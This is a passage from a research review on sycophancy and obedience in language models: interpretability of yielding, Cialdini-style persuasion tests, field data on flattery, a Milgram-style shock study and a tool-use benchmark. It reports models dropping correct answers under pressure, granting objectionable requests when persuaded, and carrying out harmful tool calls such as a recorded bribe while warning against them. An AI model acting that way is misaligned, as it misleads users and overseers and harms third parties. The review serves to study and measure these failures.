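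This is less impressive than it looks, because "*S* is greater than *I*" comes close to restating the outcome. By their definitions, *S* − *I* = *L*(wrong, with pressure) − *L*(right, without pressure), and a model yields when the wrong answer outscores the right one under pressure. The comparison leaves out only the effect of pressure on the right answer's score, which seems to matter. The line for InternLM3 was *S* = 0.87*I* − 7.0, so when *I* was 10, an *S* of about 1.7 was enough to make the model yield. Pressure had probably lowered the right answer's score as well.

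Zhang and Chen also found that pressure from a user and pressure from a group shifted the models' activations in broadly similar directions, which they call a "compliance subspace". But both kinds of prompt add a wrong answer to the question, and that alone might cause a similar shift. In InternLM3 the directions were not very similar, since user pressure moved the activations mainly along one axis of the plot and group pressure mainly along the other. Zhang and Chen did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed, so their claim about causes is untested.

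Zhang and Chen found that under aggressive group pressure, Qwen2.5 yielded more than 60% of the time even on questions where it had been almost certain, whereas InternLM3 hardly ever yielded once its confidence was fairly high. So not knowing the answer cannot explain all of Qwen2.5's yielding. But they measured confidence before applying the pressure, so they cannot tell whether a model was still confident when it yielded.

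Other work provides evidence against a single mechanism. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy across 948 situations. A classifier that saw only the text identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but the activations separated all three perfectly from layer 14 onwards. As with the two vectors that Bito and colleagues compared, some of this separation may come from prompt differences unrelated to yielding.

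### Where the wrong answer takes over

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would give if it stopped at any one of them. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Without a user's opinion in the prompt, the model came to prefer the right answer at around layers 16 to 19. With a wrong opinion in the prompt, it came to prefer the user's answer at about the same depth and never formed a strong preference for the right one. This looks more like a failure to retrieve the right answer than the later override that the paper's title implies. The researchers also patched activations between the two runs, but in Llama they did so at the last layer, where the answer is nearly complete, so the patching reveals little about where the change begins.

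*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* locates it more precisely. Patching began to restore Llama's original answer at around layer 12, several layers before the model retrieved any answer. A small set of early attention heads carried the user's opinion forward, and disabling them removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. The later heads, which normally retrieve the right answer, retrieved the user's answer when the user gave an opinion. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the user described an answer without using any of its words, which is hard to explain as copying of repeated text.

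The mechanism was different when the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Just four of the ten heads were the same, and several of the others carried the model's original, correct answer, apparently suppressing it. So the correct answer was still present in the network while the model was abandoning it.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, claims more generally that models detect a user's error even when they agree. Across twelve open models, a median of 67% of the heads that responded most to false statements were also among those that responded most to users' wrong opinions. Disabling the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements stayed at about 70%, so these heads evidently help the model resist. However, Pandey compared prompts by whether the user was wrong, not by whether the model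 agreed. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, agreed only 3.5% of the time, so its results come mostly from cases where it resisted and are weak evidence about what happens when a model yields.

### A premise that nobody states

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, avoided this problem by studying only models that had given in, and by looking for an unstated premise instead of the answer. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to work out that the country is Spain, although nobody writes "Spain". The model answered alone, and then three scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. As the model began its second reply, they checked whether the premise was among the 100 words that its internal state most favoured, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000. They subtracted the rate at which an unrelated premise appeared there, so a score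 of 0 means no trace of the real one. They also ran a version that hid the model's first answer from it.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Premise score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

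Models almost never gave in on capital cities. Nearly all the yielding came from questions about birthplaces and universities.

In three of the four models, the premise of the right answer was clearly present while the model gave the wrong one. It was present in Llama too once the model's first answer was hidden. Hiding the first answer also made Qwen3.5 4B give in on most questions, so its apparent firmness depended heavily on that answer being visible.

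A surviving premise does not prove that the model still favours the right answer. The model might work out "Spain" automatically from the question while copying its peers' answer for the capital. Ni and Zou therefore strengthened the premise inside models that had given in. The original answer became the most likely one in 41% of trials for Qwen3.5 4B, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated premise. For Qwen3.6 27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and Gemma and Llama showed no such effect. The researchers tried several strengths and picked the best results afterwards, so these figures probably overstate the effect.

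A missing premise is even weaker evidence about whether a model has changed its mind. In another test, a coordinator ordered the four models to state something false regardless of what they believed. They nearly always complied, and in three of them the original premise almost disappeared. The test was designed to produce public compliance, yet the internal reading alone would have suggested a change of mind.

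### Playing a character who is wrong

If yielding is a performance, it should resemble other kinds of role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters from the past, such as Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, for example that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, and 120 that the character would have rejected, on similar topics. They trained a probe on 1,600 ordinary statements and scaled its output so that 0 was typical of false statements and 1 of true ones.

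A prompt alone made Llama identify as the character every time, but it barely changed what the model represented as true. The researchers then tried training, with one method using 300 answers written in character. Another, Open Character Training, used a written account of the character's worldview and then the character's reflections on itself. For comparison, they included a model that had become broadly malicious after training on bad medical advice, and tested it mainly on harmful falsehoods. The results for Llama were as follows.

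| Training | Shift of false statements towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A model can therefore speak as Darwin without treating Darwin's mistakes as true, as the participant view predicts for a role set by a prompt. Deeper training, however, began to change what the model represented as true. Because the Assistant is a product of extensive training, what it represents as true may change more when it defers than when it plays a prompted role.

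Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track plausibility rather than belief, and that they applied it to statements in the user's turn instead of the model's own assertions. Its scores weakly predicted which statements a model would defend. The challenge, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," was also a form of social pressure. Models trained on in-character answers defended only about 65% of the true statements they had made, so part of what looks like disbelief is deference. Still, they defended the character's false beliefs much less often, only 14% of the time.

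### Written reasoning and stated reasons

Many models now write out their reasoning before they reply, and the reply sometimes contradicts the reasoning. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged models up to eight times on questions they had answered correctly. When Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer on a general-knowledge test, its reasoning still reached the right answer 50.7% of the time. With reasoning turned off, the text before the answer reached the right answer only 12.8% of the time.

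Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap, but it also reduced the share of correct answers the model gave up from 30.1% to 12.0%. Multiplying these rates by the share of switches that followed a correct line of thought shows that such switches rose only from 3.9% to 6.1% of questions, while all other switches fell from 26.2% to 5.9%. Reasoning mostly prevented switches in which the model's thinking had also gone wrong. Some of the remaining contradictions may be due to chance. In these cases, the model gave the right letter an average probability of 82% just before answering, so random sampling would sometimes pick a different letter, and the researchers had selected the cases where the reply was wrong.

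Asking a model why it changed its answer is even less informative. The model writes its explanation with the same pressure and its own concession still in its context. In human writing, "you're right, I misread the question" is a natural continuation whether or not anyone misread it. Claude 1.3's many false admissions of error may have been only continuations of this kind, and so may the reasons models gave Hu and Qu for changing answers when inserted lines had caused the change. A stated reason is more useful when it contradicts the answer, as when gpt-oss-120B named the correct line and then wrote that it was following the group.

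### Which kinds of yielding look like a changed judgement

The evidence that a model's own judgement changes is strongest when it accepts someone's wrong answer to a factual question. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, hiding the reply from the user made little difference to whether models did this. About a third of the 1,000 weights they selected as supporting sycophancy were also among the 1,000 that most supported updating on reliable sources. Repeating the selection for sycophancy with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours share only part of their mechanism. Together with the evidence that an opinion redirects retrieval, this suggests that the model relies too much on a poor source.

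When a model yields to a bare "Are you sure?", it looks more like compliance than a change of judgement, because the question offers no new answer to believe and the original answer often remains in the network or in the written reasoning. Some of this yielding may still be a real loss of confidence, especially on questions where the model was already unsure.

Group pressure seems to work differently in different models. The two Qwen models that Ni and Zou tested seem to have complied only publicly, since the premise of the right answer survived and strengthening it could restore that answer. It is unclear whether the same is true of Gemma and Llama.

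Public compliance is most likely when the prompt gives the model a role or an audience. The clearest examples are Bose's named runs of the Asch experiment and the fruit vote with named ballots.

Obedience requires different tests, because a model can press the next switch on a shock generator without changing its judgement about any fact. A truth probe might therefore detect nothing unusual. Researchers would have to test whether the model still represents the act as harmful while carrying it out.

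## Whether laboratory results predict yielding to users

Most people who argue with a chatbot want advice about a job or a partner, and they object when they dislike the answer. Laboratory tests of yielding have predictive validity to the extent that their results forecast how models behave in these conversations.

A pressure test might predict whether a given factor makes models yield more or less to real users, which models yield most, or how often each model yields. Suppose pushback makes model A drop 40% of its correct answers in a test and model B 20%, while the figures in real use are 4% and 1%. The test has ranked the models correctly but overstated both rates at least tenfold. A company could still use it to choose between the two models, but not to estimate how many users get bad answers.

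### Seven principles of persuasion

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. The researchers put six objectionable requests to three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. For each principle, they wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that did not. They ran every combination 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. An AI judge rated each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people (a correlation of about 0.73).

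Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with persuasion.

| Principle | What a typical prompt added | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert asks, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already granted a milder request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has taken more trouble over a favour | 24% | 31% |
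| Scarcity | The system is about to shut down | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Other people commonly do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A relative asks, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% |

Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The direction of the effect is therefore well established in the laboratory.

The rates are much less informative. The researchers pretested requests and kept those that models sometimes refused and sometimes granted. This made effects easier to detect, but the 35.3% partly reflects which requests they chose. Control rates for the same six requests ranged from 19% to 57%, so prompt details unrelated to persuasion could matter more than the persuasion did. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by these results for a similar reason.

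The commitment result has another possible explanation. The model had already complied once in the conversation before it reached the objectionable request, and models tend to continue their own patterns even when nobody is persuading them. With commitment excluded, the averages in the table rise from about 34% to 46%, an effect of 12 percentage points instead of 16.

In a preliminary study of 28,000 conversations with an older model, GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. The newer models seem more resistant, and their written reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them. But the preliminary study used an easier request, to insult the user, so the smaller effect in newer models may be partly due to the difference in requests.

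### Fictional scenes and real users

Some of the prompts told the model that it was a student and described someone walking up and asking the question. The control prompts used the same scene with a different questioner, so role-play alone cannot explain why compliance rose. But it does affect how to interpret the increase, because a student in a story would more readily help a sister than a stranger, and a model that continues the story plausibly will have the student help. No real user is the Assistant's sister, so the 22-point effect of unity may be a poor guide to how the Assistant treats users. Praise, which real users do offer, added only 7 points.

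Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works on models. They favour an explanation that combines two of the views already described, in which models learn from human text that people defer to experts, return favours and help their own group, and training on human feedback then rewards polite and cooperative replies. The experiment cannot separate these influences, because it included no base models and did not vary the rewards used in training. The researchers also suggest that the susceptibility comes from something more basic than explicit reasoning, since persuasion worked on models that reasoned first. Testing that would require running the same models with reasoning turned off.

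### Sycophancy in conversations with Claude

The main field evidence comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company randomly sampled a million conversations on its website from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier then picked out 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded these conversations for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. One example of sycophancy was agreeing that someone's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side of the story.

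Claude behaved sycophantically in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not.

These users were not staging a famous experiment, so Claude was probably not recalling published results or imitating experimental subjects. The other explanations are more plausible. A model can check few facts about relationships and spirituality, which fits a policy of yielding when unsure. An obliging character might also avoid giving offence on these subjects.

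### Why the pushback figures are a correlation

Users chose when to push back, so the conversations with pushback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Longer conversations give users more chances to object and Claude more chances to flatter. Someone who is upset may argue more and receive more reassurance from Claude. Some users may have objected because Claude had just flattered them.

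The grading could also create part of the gap, because one criterion was whether Claude kept its position when challenged. Claude can only fail that criterion if someone challenges it.

Differences in topic seem to explain little of the nine-point gap, at least for relationships. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and in 15% on average elsewhere. Relationships made up 12% of the sample, so the overall rate of 9% implies a rate of about 7% for the other topics combined. If only this difference in topic mattered, the rate would be about 9.7% with pushback and 8.9% without it, a gap of less than one point.

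By the same arithmetic, pushback explains little of the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. If pushback doubled sycophancy from 9% to 18% on every topic, the extra pushback in relationship conversations would raise their rate by only about half a percentage point. Anthropic also cites one-sided accounts, which probably matter more because Claude usually hears from only one of the people involved.

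### A Claude model as the judge

Having one Claude model grade another protects users' privacy, but the grader may share the tendencies it is supposed to detect. Anthropic checked a small number of grades by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share.

Even an unbiased judge can distort a low rate. If *t* is the true rate, *s* the share of sycophantic conversations that the judge catches and *f* the share of acceptable ones that it wrongly flags, the reported rate is *ts* + (1 − *t*)*f*. Suppose the judge catches 80% of sycophantic conversations and the reported rate is 9%. The true rate is about 10% if the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable conversations, but only about 5% if it wrongly flags 5%. With the same errors, the true rate for relationships would be 30% or 27%, which is still much higher.

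Automated judges can make far more mistakes than this. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memories, compared its sycophancy judge with human labels on 50 samples. The judge caught 81% of the failures, and 83% of the replies it flagged were failures. This implies that it wrongly flagged 5 of 19 acceptable replies, or 26%. A judge with that error rate would report at least 26% sycophancy for any model, even one that was never sycophantic. Anthropic's judge reported 9%, so it must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of acceptable replies, but the exact rate of sycophancy still depends on how large that share was.

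### Continuing conversations that had gone wrong

Anthropic tested its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, by having them continue real conversations. The procedure, which it calls stress-testing, had four steps:

1. Find guidance conversations that users had shared through the feedback button.
2. Select those in which an earlier Claude model had behaved sycophantically.
3. Give the new model part of the conversation, with the earlier model's replies presented as its own.
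4. Let the new model write the next reply, and grade that reply for sycophancy.

Flattery earlier in a conversation makes it harder for a model to reply frankly. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and a second new model also improved across personal guidance as a whole. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its view after the user pushed back, whereas Opus 4.7 said that the texts were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

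The test compares models on realistic material, but it measures how well they recover after flattery has begun. A model could recover well and still start flattering people as often as before. The selection also favours newer models, because it targets the known weaknesses of older ones and may miss new weaknesses. Because every conversation had already gone wrong, the failure rate does not measure how often a typical user encounters sycophancy.

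Anthropic trained both models on artificial relationship conversations that imitated the ways users push back. The company does not claim that this training caused the improvement, because the models also differed in many other ways.

### Predicting the direction

In both studies, models yielded more often under pressure, but Meincke and colleagues counted how often models granted objectionable requests, while Anthropic counted undue agreement and praise. Anthropic's figures make it more plausible that pressure matters in ordinary use, but Anthropic did not test any of the seven persuasion principles. The pushback from Claude's users is more like the pushback in the "Are you sure?" experiments, where models also often gave way.

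OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) allows a more direct comparison because it reports sycophancy both in a test and in live traffic. On a fixed set of messages resembling real use, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, the prevalence of sycophancy fell 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The test correctly predicted the direction of the change and came close to its relative size.

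This is only one comparison, and OpenAI had used a sycophancy score on similar conversations as a reward in training. If the model had partly learned to satisfy the grader, and the company graded live traffic in a similar way, both measurements would have improved together. The test also had to target sycophancy. OpenAI's general checks had looked good before it released the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

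Evidence on other kinds of misbehaviour suggests that difficult test questions are poor predictors of whether misbehaviour will rise or fall from one model to the next. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of prediction across successive GPT-5 models at OpenAI. One used prompts that had previously caused failures. The other took a representative sample of real conversations, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply.

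They looked at categories of forbidden content whose frequency in real use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The representative conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13, which is about chance. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, the failure rate on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

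Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories, but sycophancy was not one of them. Their method was less accurate on the two closest categories, encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusional beliefs. For GPT-5.4 it forecast rates of 10.6 and 3.1 per 100,000, both slightly below the previous model's. The actual rates rose to 32.1 and 5.2.

### Predicting the ranking

Checking whether a test ranks models correctly requires data from real use of several models, which usually only their developers have. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, compared five OpenAI models using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had each model write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then ranked the models by how often they misbehaved. Across 18 categories, the average correlation with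 the rankings from real use was 0.57 (1 would be perfect agreement). In a related analysis of three of the models by Williams and colleagues, the WildChat results identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to settle a close comparison.

Sheahan and Carroll also found that WildChat ranked 11 models from several companies almost exactly as Petri did, with a correlation of 0.973. Petri is a tool that generates artificial conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. But agreement between the two tests does not show that either ranking holds when people use the models. Both tests may be measuring general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions.

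Sycophancy tests agree with one another much less. *PARROT* (2025) describes a benchmark with separate tests for taking the user's side, mirroring their views, judging work by whose it is and accepting delusions. The correlations between these tests were below 0.3. There may therefore be no single ranking of models by sycophancy, and a test of whether models change their answers could rank them quite differently from a test of flattery.

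The way researchers reach a model can affect the results. They usually send prompts through an API, which lets software connect to the model, while most people use a website or an app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through each route. Another model played users with delusions, conspiracy theories or pseudoscientific ideas, and two research assistants graded the replies.

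GPT-5 behaved better than GPT-4o both through the API and on the website. The API tests therefore ranked the two models correctly, but they exaggerated the difference. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API.

Rankings can also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues adapted a benchmark called SpiralBench and compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with SpiralBench's results from August. Both sets of results came from the same API address and the same 14 opening prompts. In August, bad behaviour such as flattery and escalation was about ten times as common as good behaviour such as disagreeing or suggesting help, but in October good behaviour was more common by a similar margin. OpenAI had presumably changed the model without changing its name.

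### Predicting the rate

Laboratory rates vary too much between models and test designs to serve as forecasts on their own. When a user expressed doubt without suggesting another answer, Gemma 2 9B yielded on 0.8% of questions, Mistral 7B on 10.7% and Llama 3.1 8B on 38.6%, according to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes measured sycophancy, and that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions moves safety scores by 5 to 20 points.

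A high rate of changed answers may not mean that a model is doing badly. In a test called SycEval, models changed their answers in about 58% of cases, but *PARROT* notes that most of those changes were from a wrong answer to a right one.

Williams and colleagues show that failure rates in tests can be far from those in real use. The next table compares GPT-5.1's failure rate on difficult prompts with its rate in real use.

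| Category | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies | Test rate divided by field rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 29.4% | 70.4 | About 420 |
| Self-harm | 7.2% | 5.5 | About 1,300 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% | 19.7 | About 210 |
| Sexual content | 6.6% | 53.0 | About 120 |

The test rates are far higher because the researchers chose prompts that had caused trouble before. No single correction would convert them to field rates, since the ratio in the last column varies about tenfold. Sampling real conversations predicts field rates much better. Forecasts made this way were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, though one was too low by a factor of 21. The rates from WildChat were typically off by a factor of about three. GPT-5.2 also identified nearly all of the traditional tests as tests, but mistook only about 5% of real conversations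 for tests.

Anthropic's figure of 9% also isn't directly comparable with a laboratory rate per answer, because it counts conversations. The share of replies that were sycophantic could be much lower. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being sycophantic, about 10% of conversations with ten replies would contain at least one sycophantic reply.

Field rates also depend on whose conversations researchers collect. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people who had suffered psychological harm. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. Because the study selected people whose conversations had gone badly, this figure can't be treated as a general rate. But an average over everyone who asks for guidance can hide a small group who encounter sycophancy constantly.

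Finally, the deployed product may behave differently from the model researchers test. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the model mishandled single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on the company's website, where standing instructions include safety guidance. A test without those instructions would overstate the problem for website users, but might be accurate for businesses that deploy the model without similar guidance.

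Developers could test whether pushback itself causes sycophancy by adapting the method of Williams and colleagues. They would make two copies of real guidance conversations, ending just after Claude's advice, then add an objection to one copy and a neutral message of the same length to the other. Because the copies would otherwise be identical, neither the topic nor the user's mood could explain a difference in the replies. Developers could also estimate how much sycophancy pushback causes in practice by weighting the results by how often users really object.

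## Whether laboratory results predict yielding to operators and authorities

A bank that deploys an assistant may tell it to discuss only banking, and the assistant should then decline a customer's request for help with a poem. Developers train assistants to follow such instructions from operators, so some of the obedience that experimenters measure is intended. A laboratory result is evidence of a problem in real use only if the assistant should not have obeyed.

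### Proper and improper deference

Wang, whose models played auditors, borrows an idea from Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions. According to Simon, subordinates have a "zone of acceptance" within which they carry out a superior's instructions without weighing their merits. Outside that zone, they judge instructions for themselves.

It seems proper for an assistant to defer when an instruction comes from someone with real authority, concerns something that person is entitled to decide, and would not seriously harm anyone. A bank may restrict its assistant's topics, but it may not have the assistant lie about fees. A customer who merely claims to be the bank's director has no more authority than any other customer.

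Questions of fact need a stricter rule, since no superior can decide what is true. Wang takes one from auditing. A partner may challenge an estimate, but the auditor should change it only for a new reason, and the file should show what changed. The models often broke this rule. When the partner objected without giving a reason, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates moved by 24% of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's, beyond any change after a neutral request to confirm. The shift was 67% for Gemma 4 with reasoning, but only 1.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which could be due to chance. Models that revised their estimates usually justified the new figure from the case materials and mentioned the challenger only in a minority of cases, so the file would often not show that the partner's objection had prompted the change.

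Tests of obedience also need a baseline in which someone without authority makes the same request. If the model would have done the same thing for anyone who asked, the authority's rank had no effect, however bad the act was.

### Eleven models and twelve shocks

In May 2026 Pihlakas and Dagohoy published a version of Milgram's experiment with 11 open models. Each model played Alice, the teacher, while a program supplied fixed lines for the experimenter and Bob, the learner. Bob had to repeat pairs of words, and whenever he got one wrong, the experimenter told Alice to press the next of 12 shock buttons. Bob called the seventh and eighth shocks very painful, begged to stop after the ninth and tenth, and fell silent after the eleventh.

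When the model refused, the experimenter prodded it, up to five times per run. The experimenter said in the first prod that the shock would support Bob's memory, and in the last that Alice had no other choice. If the model refused again after the fifth prod, the run ended.

The researchers varied three things, which gave eight conditions:

- whether the model could still see its own earlier comments, or only the words "PRESSED" and "REFUSE";
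- whether the last prod threatened to shut the model down;
- whether the program recorded every second shock as given without asking the model.

Each model had 30 runs in each condition, or 2,640 runs in total. The table shows how many runs reached the last shock. The condition closest to Milgram's kept the model's comments, included no threat and left every shock to the model.

| Model | All conditions (of 240) | Closest to Milgram (of 30) | Average last button, closest to Milgram |
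|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2 24B | 230 | 28 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 202 | 15 | 10.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 183 | 20 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74 | 0 | 7.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61 | 1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 0 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 7 | 0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 3 | 0 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |

Only 800 runs, or 30%, reached the final shock, and three models account for 615 of those. Pihlakas and Dagohoy's summary, that most models "reached or approached" the final shock, is therefore generous. In the condition closest to Milgram's, 20% of runs reached it, compared with 65% of Milgram's men. The researchers did no significance tests, but the differences between models are far too large to be noise.

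Gemma readily followed the first instruction, but prods never changed its answer. It gave all 202 of its final shocks without being prodded, and whenever it refused, it kept refusing until the run ended. LFM2 behaved more like Milgram's subjects. It typically first refused at around the ninth button, and in the runs that reached the last shock it needed about 1.5 prods on average. The threat of shutdown made little difference (406 final shocks with it, 394 without), although a model saw the threat only after refusing five times.

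Pihlakas and Dagohoy report that models expressed distress while continuing to press buttons, as Milgram's subjects did. They saw this in the transcripts but have not counted how often it happened. Some models also refused early but later carried on. In two conditions, gpt-oss-20b had a run in which it refused to press the first button and later pressed the last one.

### Refusals that the program threw away

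Some of the apparent obedience came from the software, which searched each reply for "PRESSED", "REFUSE" or a few similar phrases. When it found none, it deleted the reply from the conversation and prompted the model again, up to ten times. It therefore did not count "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" as a refusal.

This can make a reluctant model obey. Suppose a model declines 80% of the time in words the program cannot read and presses the button the other 20% of the time. If its attempts are independent, it has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of pressing the button within ten attempts.

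The problem mainly affected OpenAI's two open models. Depending on the condition, 33% to 62% of gpt-oss-120b's replies and 32% to 48% of gpt-oss-20b's were unreadable, compared with less than 10% for most other models. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think that most of these replies were refusals, but they have not checked. The program could also mistake a refusal for obedience, because it counted any reply containing "pressed" as a shock unless the reply opened with a refusal it recognised. For example, it would have counted "I'm sorry, but this button should not be pressed" as a shock.

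The results for the gpt-oss models are therefore an unreliable measure of obedience, but the same fault could easily occur in real use. Software that runs agents often requires replies in a fixed format and retries when it does not get one. An operator could override a model's refusals this way without knowing that the model had refused.

### Whether the models took the shocks to be real

Pihlakas and Dagohoy write that the models thought the shocks "were or could have been real", but they did not test this. Their claim is open to doubt because Milgram's experiment is among the most famous in psychology, and the model gave a shock by writing a word in a conversation, with no machine attached. Expressions of distress do not show that a model believed the shocks were real, since a model writing a story about a distressed teacher would produce them too.

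If the models took the scene for fiction, the results probably overstate how readily they would harm a real person. Perry and colleagues found a similar pattern among Milgram's subjects. But a model that recognised a test of its ethics might also refuse more than usual, and MiniMax and Kimi may have done so. Asking each model after a run what it thought was happening would help a little, but giving it a tool that appeared to control a device would help more.

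### A superior's order in one sentence

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models with tools carried out harmful requests. The 108 requests were clearly wrong but sounded like ordinary office work, such as filtering out job applicants who had attended public schools or deleting emails before a court could ask for them. Each of 30 models received every request in five languages, with 21 general-purpose tools for tasks such as sending messages and changing records. An AI judge read the model's words and tool calls and decided whether the model had carried out the harmful act.

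The researchers sent each request both alone and with one sentence of pressure. The operator's standing instructions either told the model to refuse harmful requests (the "ethical" version) or did not (the neutral version). The table shows how often models acted harmfully.

| Pressure | Example of the added sentence | Ethical instructions | Neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.35% | 12.27% |
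| Peers | Everyone here does it this way | 1.74% | 10.68% |
| Urgency | The deadline is in an hour | 2.49% | 14.03% |
| Authority | A vice-president called and wants this urgently | 3.04% | 14.76% |
| Small step | This slightly extends what we already approved | 3.14% | 15.02% |
| Justification | The legal department has reviewed it | 3.79% | 15.10% |

A superior's order raised the rate of harmful action by 0.7 percentage points under the ethical instructions and by 2.5 points under the neutral ones. In a regression on the 27 models that ever acted harmfully, the order multiplied the odds of harmful action by about 1.4 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.8). The effect of rank may be smaller, because the example sentence also includes a claim of urgency, and urgency alone accounted for part of the increase.

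The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 never acted harmfully under any kind of pressure, in 6,480 trials each. Six models, four of them from the Qwen3 family, produced about three quarters of the harmful actions. These differences matter far more to an operator choosing a model than the average effect of a vice-president's phone call.

The operator's instructions also mattered much more than the superior's order. Replacing the ethical instructions with the neutral ones raised harmful action from 2.76% to 13.64% and multiplied the odds by about 11. Much of the models' good behaviour was therefore appropriate obedience to the operator. Even under the ethical instructions, however, Llama 3.1 8B acted harmfully on 40.2% of requests in Hindi, compared with 1.2% in English.

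### Objecting and acting at once

In one Portuguese trial, a user asked Qwen3 14B to bribe an environmental inspector and record the payment as consulting. The model called the payment tool with the instruction to skip verification, changed the transaction's description, and then warned the user that bribery was prohibited.

Bonás and colleagues call this a "say-do gap". The judge found one in 8.6% of the sessions where a model made a substantive tool call, and in half of Llama 4 Scout's sessions of that kind. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand and agreed with 14 of the judge's 21 say-do labels. Correcting for the judge's false positives and missed cases gives an estimate of 12.9%, with a range from 4.9% to 24.1%.

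The researchers later replayed the stored tool calls in a simulated company. In 69% of the say-do cases, the calls changed something, for example by deleting a file or altering a record. A test based only on the model's words would have scored many of these sessions as safe. The Milgram-style study has a related weakness, since a model's expressions of distress are weak evidence of whether it will press the next button.

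### Principals and teachers

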